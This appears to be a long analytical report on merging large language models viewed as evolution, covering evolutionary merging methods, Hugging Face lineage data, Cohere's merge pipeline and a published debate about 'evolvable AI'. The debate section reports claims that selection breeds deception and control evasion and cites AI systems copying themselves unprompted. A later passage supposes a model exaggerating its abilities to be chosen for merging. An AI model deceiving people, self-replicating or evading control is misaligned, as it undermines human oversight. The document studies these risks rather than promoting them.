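Other methods let successful children reproduce, which brings them closer to evolution in the biological sense. GENOME, from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, starts with ten adapters trained on different kinds of data for a base model of about two billion weights. It mixes random pairs to create a first population and scores each member on 200 examples of a new task. A member's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. For parents with scores f₁ and f₂,

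child = [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] × parent 1 + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] × parent 2.

If the parents score 60% and 40%, the child is 0.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second. GENOME then mutates some weights by making small random changes to them. It keeps the highest scorers and fills the remaining places by a random draw weighted by score.

The formula blends the two parents, because their shares always add up to one. Without mutation, repeated crosses can only produce mixtures of the original ten adapters, and those mixtures tend to become more alike. Choosing parents in proportion to score is also weak selection. A model that scores 60% is only 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 50%, so much of the selection pressure comes from keeping the top scorers.

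Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 54.8% over the best model in the starting population, across 12 sets of test questions. An extended version, GENOME+, beat an earlier population method called Model Swarms by 10.75% on average. That margin can't be attributed to merging and selection alone, because GENOME+ also moves each model towards the best performers and combines the answers of several models at the end.

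Later systems keep the same loop but change parts of it. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a generator to propose mixing weights instead of relying on fixed rules for random mutation, and it uses the best merged models as parents in the next round. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) draws the mixing weights at random and evolves the tasks along with the models.

### Competition and choice of mates

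Always selecting the top scorers can soon fill a population with near-copies of one model. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) presents M2N2, a method designed to prevent this. M2N2 keeps an archive of models, merges two at a time, and adds the child if it outperforms the archive's worst member.

For each merge, M2N2 picks a random split point in the list of weights. One parent might have a share of 0.8 before the split and 0.2 after it. At shares of 1 and 0, the child takes everything before the split from one parent and everything after it from the other, as in chromosomal crossover. Neighbouring weights then tend to stay together, and after several generations a model can consist of many segments with different ancestry.

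The method also makes models compete for credit. Each question has a fixed reward, split equally among the models that answer it correctly. If the reward is 1 point, ten models that answer the same question get 0.1 each. A specialist that answers six questions no other model can answer therefore scores 6 points, more than the 5 points of a model that answers fifty questions that nine others also answer.

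M2N2 chooses the first parent by this competitive score. It chooses the second by "attraction", which for parents A and B is

g(A, B) = Σⱼ [cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × max(s(xⱼ | B) − s(xⱼ | A), 0).

Here s is a model's score on question xⱼ, cⱼ is the question's reward, zⱼ is the archive's total score on it, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. B is therefore attractive if it succeeds where A fails, particularly on questions few other models can answer.

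Abrantes and colleagues first used M2N2 to evolve small handwritten-digit classifiers, starting from random weights. M2N2 matched the accuracy of CMA-ES in about a fifteenth of the time. An ordinary genetic algorithm with crossover improved quickly at first, then lost diversity and settled on a worse solution. Reducing competition in M2N2 had a similar effect.

They then merged two descendants of Llama-2-7B, one trained for mathematics and the other for agent tasks such as online shopping. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the overall score.

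| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Agent parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 ± 0.63 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 ± 1.14 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 ± 1.34 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 ± 0.48 |
| CMA-ES, one share per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 ± 1.31 |

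Abrantes and colleagues gained 2.3 points from split points when they merged language models, which is reasonable evidence for their claim that split points play a crucial role. They say the same of attraction, but it added only 0.45 points, less than the variation between runs, so this experiment does not show that choosing complementary mates helped language models. Attraction did help when they merged two digit classifiers that had each learned half of the digits.

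Selection also did not prevent dilution. The best merged model kept almost all of the shopping skill but only 54% of the mathematics parent's score. Sending each task to the right parent would have averaged 81.55, which is 18 points more than M2N2.

Traits that selection doesn't score sometimes survive. When Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators and selected them only on Japanese captions, the merged model still understood English ones. They also suggest that a population evolving by merging will stay mergeable, because a model that drifts too far from the others will stop producing good children and die out. They have not tested this, but it would extend the earlier argument that sexual populations favour genes that mix well.

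### Model kinship and inbreeding

Hu and colleagues instead choose which models to merge by model kinship, the similarity between the models' task vectors. They compared kinship with merge gain, which is the merged model's average score minus the average of its parent models' scores.

Among merges that users had posted on Hugging Face, the correlation between kinship and merge gain was −0.50 (p = 0.063). Close relatives tended to produce smaller gains, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These figures imply a sample of only about 15 merges. Kinship correlated more strongly with the size of the change, whether a gain or a loss (−0.59, p = 0.023). Some correlation of this kind is expected, because averaging two nearly identical models produces nearly the same model.

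Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with three descendants of Mistral-7B. The first strategy repeatedly merged the top scorers, and its best average score stopped rising at 68.72 in the second generation. The second strategy also merged the best model with a distant relative, and reached 69.06 in the third generation and 69.13 in the fifth. Merging at random reached 68.55. The final difference of 0.41 points between the first two strategies could be chance, especially as the second produced more models to choose from, 15 compared with 11.

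The individual merges in this experiment fit the inbreeding comparison poorly. The largest gain, 2.16 points, came from parents with a kinship of 0.93. These parents, which can be identified from the reported scores, were openchat-3.5 and one of its children. Merging openchat with another of its children, at a kinship of 0.58, lost 3.83 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that kinship above 0.9 among the top models can be a signal to stop merging, but applying that rule strictly would have prevented the most successful merge.

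Inbreeding harms animals mainly because relatives often carry the same harmful recessive alleles, which do damage only when offspring inherit two copies. A merged model has just one value for each weight, so it has no counterpart to a recessive allele. The comparison does hold for the loss of variation. A breeder can't improve a herd of identical animals by choosing among them, and merging identical models produces nothing new.

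In another test, by Gilestro, three lineages of adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lineages that merged with a contemporary from another lineage every time finished with an average accuracy of 0.27. Those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier, a much closer relative, finished at 0.66. Lineages that never merged did best, at 0.80.

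Gilestro's explanation is that an ancestor lacks its descendant's newest skills but answers questions in the same way, so the two do not conflict. This is probably only part of the explanation, because when Gilestro moved the conflicting skills to earlier or later generations, the timing of the collapse did not shift with them.

### Evolving populations of adapters

In the same population, selection between lineages made average accuracy rise faster at first but barely changed final accuracy. Gilestro added a rule that replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest after each generation. The rule raised final accuracy from 0.796 to 0.804 without merging, and from 0.792 to 0.793 when lineages could decline a merge that did not help. Every lineage eventually learned all six skills, and a single adapter trained on the whole curriculum also reached only 0.80, so selection had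 little room to raise the final score.

In *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, Kumaresan (2026) tested a more elaborate form of adapter evolution and found that it did harm. The system has 16 adapters on a base model of about 150 million weights, and a router picks four adapters for each input. During training, the system periodically removes the adapter with the worst fitness score, merges a fifth of its weights into its most similar neighbour, and replaces it with a mutated copy of a fitter adapter.

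Kumaresan found that adding death, inheritance and mutation together increased the language model's loss by 0.028 nats (p = 0.047), which raised perplexity from about 13.3 to 13.7. A second comparison gave almost the same estimate but with weaker significance (p = 0.074). A redesigned router, unrelated to evolution, reduced the loss by 0.043 nats (p = 0.006). A system with only the evolutionary parts would therefore have been worse than the original.

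It is less clear which part of the evolutionary process caused the damage. When Kumaresan switched off the transfer of weights from dying adapters in three runs, perplexity got 3.2% worse in the first, 1.65% better in the second and 0.2% worse in the third, so the test does not establish whether this inheritance helps. In one run, adapters that had received more inherited weights also survived more rounds of selection, with a correlation of 0.999, but older adapters had had more time to do both.

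The records from that run suggest that a poor fitness score was to blame, though Kumaresan doubts it. The 22 adapters that died all scored either 0 or −0.015625, and nine of them were at most about 1,000 training steps old. With scores that coarse, it would be hard to distinguish a bad adapter from one that had only just started learning.

A smaller experiment suggests that selection is useful when adapters have already specialised. Kumaresan compared two ways of training a router to choose between adapters specialised in four artificial domains. Selection, which tried random changes and favoured the successful ones, closed 56% of the gap between a random router and a perfect one. Ordinary gradient training closed 0.2%, because it gets no information about adapters that the router does not pick. When the adapters had not already specialised, selection either made almost no progress or undid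 earlier training.

This may explain why selection worked for Akiba and colleagues but not in Kumaresan's full system. Akiba and colleagues chose how to combine finished specialist models, whereas Kumaresan's system began removing adapters while they were still learning. But the evidence against evolving adapters during training comes from only one small base model, with three runs per condition and one set of rules for death and mutation.

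### Scoring models by agreement

All of these searches need a source of correct answers or some other external measure of quality. Gilestro simulated what happens without one. The simulation has 60 agents, each with 12 loci, which evolve for 80 generations. The value of each allele depends on the others that accompany it, so good combinations are hard to find. An agent's score is

g × true fitness + (1 − g) × conformity,

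where conformity is how closely the agent agrees with the rest of the population. When part of the score came from true fitness, and the population also had recombination and a rule that preserved diversity, it came close to the best possible solution. When g was zero, it converged on a wrong answer that all its members shared.

Gilestro points out that the setup guarantees that this version fails. With g at zero, a correct agent that disagrees with the majority gets a low score, and nothing in the simulation can reveal that it is right. The result shows what happens without any outside checks, not how often real populations of models lack them. The other two failures were less predetermined. Without recombination, the population got stuck on solutions that no small change could improve, and without the diversity rule, it settled too early on a worse answer.

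A partial check may not be enough either. Suppose a correct but unusual agent has a true fitness of 0.9 and a conformity of 0.2, while a typical agent has 0.4 and 0.8. The correct agent scores higher only if g is above about 0.55. Akiba and colleagues' search avoided this problem for mathematical ability by marking answers against known solutions. A developer who selected models mainly by having them grade one another would face it.

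## How much merging takes place, and who decides what is merged?

Most merging happens outside the experiments described so far. Hobbyists merge models that strangers have published, and companies merge specialist models trained by their own teams. Published merges make up a small share of public models, but the records are poor and mostly leave out merging within companies.

### Public models, adapters and merges

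Hugging Face had 3,265,679 public models on 23 November 2026, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry. Laufer and colleagues had mapped 1.86 million in 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports that users created about 100,000 of the site's models in 2022 and 1.15 million in 2025.

The best breakdown by type comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected records for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, of which 750,495 had usable ancestry records. Removing faulty links left a network of 685,139 models.

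| Type | Models | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61,386 | 9.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 243,502 | 35.5% |
| Adapter | 270,177 | 39.4% |
| Quantised model (a compressed copy) | 124,908 | 18.2% |
| Merged model | 14,455 | 2.1% |

The shares add up to 104%, presumably because some models count under two types. Adapters outnumber merges by about 19 to 1.

Despite the paper's title, the network must include other kinds of models besides language models, because it has over 240,000 more models than had a text-generation tag on the whole site nine months later. Their inclusion probably makes merging look rarer among language models than it is. The Substack newsletter manlius, summarising a map of public models by Horwitz and colleagues, notes that developers merge language models much more often than vision models. Makers of image generators tend to use adapters instead.

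The number of adapters also does not measure horizontal transfer. Each adapter in the table was trained for a particular base model. If a user attaches it to a different model and publishes nothing, the transfer leaves no record. All 270,177 adapters are therefore possible donors, but nobody knows how many have been attached to a second model.

### What a single-parent tree leaves out

Laufer and colleagues used only their 191,072 fine-tuning links to study how traits pass from parent to child. They left out merges so that each model would have at most one parent. When they measured the shapes of whole families, they included merged models but kept only the first parent listed.

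A family tree that keeps only one parent for each merge can leave out most of a model's ancestry. NeuralBeagle14-7B, for example, combines 14 sets of weights, according to the newsletter Interconnects, so such a tree would omit 13 of them. If the model had inherited a skill from one of those 13, the skill would appear to be new.

Merges also join separate family trees. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all public models could form one connected network. Wei and colleagues' data already contain a group of 299,490 connected models, 43.7% of the total. If every model in this group except the founder had one parent, there would be 299,489 parent–child links. The group has 324,020, so at least 24,531 of its links lead to a second or later parent.

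However, the group is weak evidence that weights pass between model families. It includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, base models whose weights cannot be averaged because their architectures are too different. Some of the links must therefore represent something else, possibly models used together as connected parts. Wei and colleagues give Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as an example of a merge, and list an image encoder and a Qwen language model as its parents. Eagle connects these two networks so that the language model can respond to images, but it does not blend their weights. The label "merge" seems to cover any model with several listed parents.

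### Missing and false parentage

Hugging Face lets users name a model's parents on the model's page, but does not require this or check what they write. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models list no parent (cited in Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Wei and colleagues lacked a usable record for 71%. Some of these are base models with no parent, but many are probably descendants of other models.

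The data probably miss a larger share of merges than of adapters. An adapter's configuration file usually names its base model, because software needs that information to load the adapter, and Wei and colleagues used these files when a model's tags gave no parent. A merged model works without any record of its parents, and if its creator lists only one, it will look like a fine-tuned model. Models like Eagle have the opposite effect and raise the count of merges.

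A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If f is the share of labelled merges that really combine weights, and c is the share of real merges that have the label, the true number is

14,455 × f / c.

With f = 0.8 and c = 0.4, there would be about 29,000 merges, or 1.1% of all the models on the site in February. If c were 0.1, meaning only one merge in ten had the label, there would be about 116,000, or 4.5%. These values of f and c are guesses, but merges are a small minority in both cases.

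Records of a model's origins are sometimes false. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the makers of Llama3-V had copied much of the model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how widely the weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, whereas unrelated models typically have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim.

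Weights can also reveal which parents went into a merge and in what proportions. Consider again the base model with weights (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and the child (0.70, 0.10, 0.15), made by averaging parents A and B. Subtracting the base from the child gives

(0.20, 0.30, 0.05) = 0.5 × (0.40, 0, −0.10) + 0.5 × (0, 0.60, 0.20).

The two vectors on the right are the parents' task vectors, so each parent's share must have been one half. Bin Adil and Aamir do this for real models by sampling the same positions in each model and finding the shares that best fit the child. Subtracting the base is essential because models from one family have nearly identical weights, and the differences between them identify the parents. For one merge made with DARE and TIES, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published recipe. For a SLERP merge, the method almost perfectly recovered how the shares changed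 from layer to layer (r = 0.999).

The method works less well on merged models that have been trained further. Its main statistic is the proportion by which adding more parents reduces the error left by the best single parent. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tuned model tested as if it were a merge about 0.25. The tool reports a merge at 0.30 or above, only about 0.05 more than the score of the ordinary fine-tuned model. It also needs the right candidate parents, and it cannot analyse merges that change the number of layers. So far Bin Adil and Aamir have used the tool to map the ancestry of only 55 models, too few to correct the public counts.

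### Merging inside a company

Public records show even less about merges that companies make while developing a model. A detailed account exists for Command A, a language model with 111 billion weights. According to Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the company took six steps after pretraining:

1. It fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions.
2. It trained six copies of the result into experts in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved documents.
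3. It merged the six experts.
4. It trained six new experts from the merged model using reinforcement learning, with methods suited to each area.
5. It merged those experts.
6. It trained the resulting model further to improve its writing style and the way it interacts with people.

Cohere's six experts in each round started from the same weights, so their hidden units were numbered the same way and they had limited time to diverge. The second six started from the first merge, so each inherited some of what the first six had learned. In biological terms, each merge crossed six siblings, and the second six were offspring of the first cross.

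Cohere also included data from other domains in each expert's training to keep the experts compatible. To find experts that harmed the others' performance, it used leave-one-out merges, which combine all the experts except one. For example, if the mathematics score rises when the multilingual expert is left out, that expert may have been interfering. With six experts, this takes six extra merges, compared with 63 for every possible combination.

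A score can rise when an expert is removed from a merge even if that expert was not interfering with the others. If six experts have equal shares that add up to one, removing one raises each remaining share from 16.7% to 20%. The mathematics score could then improve simply because the mathematics expert is diluted less. Keeping the other experts' coefficients fixed and giving the removed expert's share to the base model would distinguish this effect from interference.

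Cohere says this approach lets teams work in parallel and choose their own data and training methods. The company says it can also adjust the balance between skills by changing the experts' shares, without retraining. It calls Command A the first large-scale attempt to combine several parallel tracks of experts in this way.

Cohere's staff chose all the parents, trained them to be merged and decided which child to keep. But someone counting models on Hugging Face would normally see only the finished model and miss both rounds of merging. The 2.1% figure therefore covers what people publish as merges, and is little help in estimating how much merging contributed to the models companies release.

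### Merging between developers

Hobbyists usually merge models they didn't train. Merging became popular with image generators in 2022, when users blended versions of Stable Diffusion to get new artistic styles. By early 2024, it had become popular with language models too. Interconnects quotes a Reddit user's explanation: "People do model merges because it's easy." Training a model takes expensive hardware and expertise, whereas a free program called mergekit can combine existing models on an ordinary computer.

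MythoMax, a merge from that period, blends the models Hermes, Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn. Such merges can combine the work of developers who have never been in contact. DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera is an intermediate case, because an outside firm made the merge but DeepSeek had trained both parent models.

When developers merge each other's models, the models usually belong to the same family. Many hobbyists, for example, merged models from different developers that all descended from Mistral-7B. Publishing weights lets others merge them without the developers' cooperation, but it doesn't resolve mismatches in architecture or vocabulary. A trait can therefore pass much more easily between strangers' models that share a base than between two unrelated families owned by one company.

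Some merged models reach many users. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a set of models made by evolutionary merging that had been downloaded about 96,600 times by 22 April 2026. About 33,000 of those downloads were of the official versions. The rest were of copies that other people had compressed or republished, so most downloads came through people who had no part in choosing which models to merge.

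### The dispute over breeding and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success depends on competition in an open environment and human control erodes. According to the paper, selection in such an environment reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

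The argument starts from the premise that evolution needs only things that multiply, pass on their traits, vary and differ in success. Digital systems can meet these conditions. In Tierra, a simulation from over 30 years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone intending it, some evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying code.

A second premise is that AI could evolve faster than organisms. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper attributes this partly to adapters, merges and inherited weights, which let systems preserve and recombine useful changes. It compares this borrowing to horizontal gene transfer in bacteria.

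The third premise is that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it evade control, whereas a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever can escape it.

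The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how close this danger is. His response to them, shortened from an earlier essay, appeared in the same journal in July 2026. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that people domesticate AI by choosing which systems to copy and improve, often for obedience and helpfulness. They accepted that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

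Much of the disagreement concerns open-weight models. Müller's team argues that copying and changing these models is cheap, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones succeed. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection is still not blind when many people select for different reasons. Thousands of independent breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a conscious plan. Boudry thinks this variety of aims makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

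Müller's team also argues that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may favour docility, while later users favour engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm but attributes the harm to the people who want those traits, so on this view a model bred for a harmful purpose is still domesticated.

They also disagree about whether a selector needs to understand what it selects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders chose dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

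The comparison with dogs is less reassuring for merged models. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one request in 10,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 requests reveals no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%.

Every copy of that model has the same flaw, so a million requests would produce about 100 failures. A rare fault in one dog affects far fewer people before its owner or breeder notices.

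Boudry has a stronger case when he denies that greater ability must bring a drive to dominate. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control, though they are weak evidence about systems that can write software and use the internet, because they act only on a chessboard. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, and the experiments involved copying existing systems, not choosing which models to merge.

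### Who controls today's merges?

An article on the website Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction, including who mates with whom. Today's merges count as breeding by that definition, because a person usually chooses the parents, the formula and each parent's share. Even in an evolutionary search, people supply the starting models and write the scoring rule.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a more detailed test of whether a system can create new instances on its own, keep heritable changes, vary, face selection and act on its environment. Merging provides variation and heredity, and benchmarks provide selection. But an ordinary merged model does not start its own reproduction, and it cannot act on the outside world unless someone connects it to tools.

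Nobody controls the whole population, though. Once a company has published a model's weights, it has little practical control over who merges them. Laufer and colleagues found that even the licence differed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. The changes tended to be from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's licence. Boudry's picture of many independent breeders therefore fits public merging better than central control or a wild ecosystem.

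People who merge models independently may still select for the same traits. Many people merging language models have wanted a high position on the same leaderboard, whereas dog breeders wanted hunters, herders and companions. Hu and colleagues described inbreeding among Mistral-7B descendants. Their example comes from one line of merges in one family, but it shows that independent choices can reduce variety when people share a measure of success.

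Choosing parents by their leaderboard scores can also change traits the leaderboard does not measure. If scores follow a bell curve and developers choose parents from the top tenth, those parents average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If another trait has a correlation of r with the score and the relationship is linear, the parents' average for that trait is 1.75r standard deviations above its mean. With r = 0.2, the shift is 0.35 standard deviations, even if no developer knows the trait exists. Whether merging then passes the trait on depends on the method and on how many parents have it.

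A model's own output sometimes influences whether it is chosen for merging. Interconnects quotes a mergekit tutorial that advises users to ask each model about its strengths before merging it. A model that exaggerates its abilities could then become a parent more often than an equally good model that does not. This would select, on a small scale, for a misleading trait that no one wanted, which is closer to what Müller's team fears than to deliberate breeding. One piece of advice from 2024 does not show that such selection is common, and testing the merged model would limit its effect.

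Downloads are a weaker form of selection than they may appear, because a model reproduces only when someone uses it to make another model. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was the image generator FLUX.1-dev. *Darwin Family* presents downloads of its models as a sign of adoption, but they do not show how many new models were made from them.

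Most published models have no known descendants. Wei and colleagues found only 29,286 models with both a parent and at least one child, about 5% of the derived models in their network. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation. A few lineages are much longer, including some that Laufer and colleagues found to be nearly 40 generations deep. But a typical lineage is short, so selection has few chances to accumulate changes in it.

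Developers also tend to return to the original parent. To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the new models that appeared in the 90 days after each model's release. They calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z),

where X is the number built on the model but not its parents, Z is the number built on its parents but not the model, and Y is the number built on both. The average was −0.53. For a single model, a score of −0.5 could mean that three developers built on its parent for every one who built on the model itself.

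The measure is biased against merges, because a merged model has several parents and descendants of any parent count towards Z. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more likely than merged models to become new starting points. Their result therefore doesn't show whether merged models are worse at founding lineages or have more competition from their parents.

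Merging would come much closer to the ecosystem scenario if software chose the parents, published the children and used their popularity to choose the next parents, without anyone approving the results. GRAFT and the evolutionary searches already automate the choice of parents, but their developers still decide what counts as success and whether to release the best model.

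## Does merging make traits spread faster?

The idea that merging makes traits spread faster combines three claims. Merging might bring useful traits together in one model sooner, raise the performance that models finally reach, or increase the share of models that have a particular trait. One can be true without the others. For example, a merge might combine two skills a month before further training would have, but perform no better than the trained model and never be built on. There is fairly good evidence that merging combines traits sooner, but only weak evidence that it raises final performance. There is almost no evidence about the share of public models that acquire a trait this way.

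Biologists also distinguish how fast a population adapts from how fit it eventually becomes. According to *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*, some theories hold that recombination helps organisms adapt quickly enough to survive competition with others that are also evolving, but does not lead to higher fitness in the long run.

### The Fisher–Muller effect

The Fisher–Muller effect, which the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller described in the early 1930s, spares a lineage a long wait for its second useful mutation. Suppose one line of bacteria has a useful mutation A and a rival line has another, B. Without recombination, B has to arise again in a cell that already has A. If B arises with probability u per cell per generation and n cells have A, the average wait is about

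1 / (nu) generations.

If a million cells carry mutation A, and mutation B arises at a rate of one in a billion per cell per generation, B will take an average of about 1,000 generations to appear in a cell that already has A. Recombination can put A and B in the same cell without this wait. Without recombination, the line carrying A competes with the line carrying B. Biologists call this clonal interference, and *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that it can drastically slow adaptation in asexual populations.

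*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) tested the theory in *E. coli*. Half of the populations had a plasmid that moves chromosomal genes between cells, and the other half had the same plasmid without a gene needed for transfer. Half of each group lacked a DNA repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about thirtyfold. Eight populations of each of the four combinations evolved for 1,000 generations. The table gives their average gain in fitness.

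| Mutation rate | With recombination | Without recombination |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 32% |
| Low | 32% | 29% |

Recombination added about 11 percentage points at the high mutation rate and 3 at the low one, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.038). This fits the theory, because useful mutations compete more when many arise at once.

Cooper also tracked useful mutations in one gene as they spread. From first detection, they took an average of 300 generations to reach every cell in a population with recombination, compared with 900 without it. This comparison covered only four populations with recombination and two without, and one of two statistical tests fell short of the usual threshold. Cooper also found signs of competition between mutations. In the two populations without recombination, cells with the mutation began with advantages of 3.4%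 and 4.6% over their contemporaries, but later had disadvantages of 2.6% and 0.1% because rival cells had acquired other useful mutations.

AI developers face a weaker version of this problem. They do not have to wait for a skill to arise by chance, since they can train an existing model to have it. A less successful model also does not die out as long as someone stores its weights. What merging can save is time. If skill A takes a days to train, skill B takes b days and a merge takes m days, then

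training in sequence takes a + b days,

training in parallel and merging takes max(a, b) + m days.

If two skills take 10 and 8 days to train, training them one after the other takes 18 days. Training them in parallel and then spending a day merging the models takes 11. The amount of training is the same either way. Merging helps more when a developer has published a specialist model's weights but not its training data, because outsiders can then merge the skill but cannot easily train it again.

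### Merged specialists

Gilestro looked for the Fisher–Muller effect by merging the three specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On the easy versions of these tasks, the merged models had higher average scores than the best specialist. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, Gilestro reports 0.65 for the merged model and 0.59 for the best specialist over five training runs. With seven billion weights, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81 over three runs, and the merged model scored higher in each.

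The result also held for SmolLM2, a base model of 1.7 billion weights from a different laboratory. The merge scored 0.66 and the best specialist 0.61. On each model's worst type of task, the merge scored 0.32 and the best specialist 0.13. With the smallest base model, the TIES merge's overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but plain averaging's lead was not (p = 0.09).

A merged model can have the best average score without being the best at any one task. Suppose two specialists each score 0.9 on their own task and 0.3 on the other's, for an average of 0.6. A child that scores 0.7 on both tasks has a higher average than either parent. It combines their two traits, but each trait is weaker than in the parent that specialized in it.

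Even the score of 0.7 in the example requires the child to get more than half of each specialist's gain from half of that specialist's weight changes. If performance changed in a straight line between the parents, the child would score 0.6 on both tasks, no better on average than its parents. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026), which studies merging prompts instead of weights, shows that an exact blend cannot beat the best founder of a population under this straight-line condition.

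Gilestro's merges apparently did so on these easy tasks, though not on the hard ones described earlier.

### Six generations of merging

A single merge cannot show whether an early advantage lasts, but Gilestro's six-generation experiment with three lineages of adapters can. The six skills were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, choosing sensible continuations, finding answers in a passage, answering yes/no questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each generation had three steps:

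1. Each lineage continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of one new skill. It also reviewed 150 examples of skills it had learned earlier, to prevent forgetting.
2. Depending on the experimental group, the lineage could or had to merge with a partner. The merge averaged the two adapters in proportions of 50:50, 30:70 or 70:30, whichever scored best on 20 validation questions per skill.
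3. Gilestro tested the result on 60 other questions per skill, and it became the parent of the next generation.

The lineages learned the skills in different orders. In the first two generations, a partner's skills were all new to the lineage merging with it. By the sixth generation, every lineage had learned all six skills, so merging could not add new ones. The table gives the average final accuracy across all six skills, based on three training runs per group.

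| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the child scores better than the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |
| The same, but review self-generated examples of old skills | 0.31 |

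Merging brought skills together sooner. At the start, the lineages that could decline a merge scored 0.68, while those that never merged scored 0.60. But the lead had disappeared by the fifth generation. The lineages that could decline a merge finished 0.03 behind in one run and 0.01 ahead in the other two. Both groups ended close to the 0.80 that a single adapter reached with all six skills, which Gilestro takes to be the most one adapter can hold.

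Lineages forced to merge with others showed no harm for three generations, then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Besides failing to gain new skills, they lost skills they had already been trained in, finishing at 0.24 on those, while lineages that never merged or could decline to merge stayed near 0.78. Conflicting answer conventions do not explain the timing, because when Gilestro held back the conflicting skills until the last two generations, the collapse began before they were introduced. The remaining possible causes are the age of the adapters and the number of skills they hold, which the experiment could not separate because both rise with each generation.

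The lineages that could decline merges avoided the collapse by merging less and less. They turned down 44% of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth. Refusals also rose, from 44% to 89%, in a second set of runs where partners had nothing new at first, the most to offer in the middle and nothing new again at the end. This does not support the explanation that lineages refused more merges because their partners had less to offer. Merging for two generations and then stopping did just as well, so the benefit came from stopping in time, and judging each merge separately added nothing.

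The early lead is evidence for the Fisher–Muller effect, but it does not show that merging saves training. A merged child benefits from the examples that two lineages trained on, rather than just one. If the three lineages had pooled their data, one model could have trained on three skills per generation and covered all six in two generations, with the same number of new examples. The advantage of merging therefore depends on something preventing the lineages from sharing data. The lineage that could decline merges also had several candidates to choose from each time, which may have contributed to its lead.

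### Merging unrelated public models

Gilestro's specialists had clearly different skills, but the public models available to a hobbyist may overlap or conflict. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how well such models merge. They used four base models of three to eight billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and 12 published fine-tuned descendants of each base model. The descendants specialised in areas such as finance, medicine, Italian and controlling household devices.

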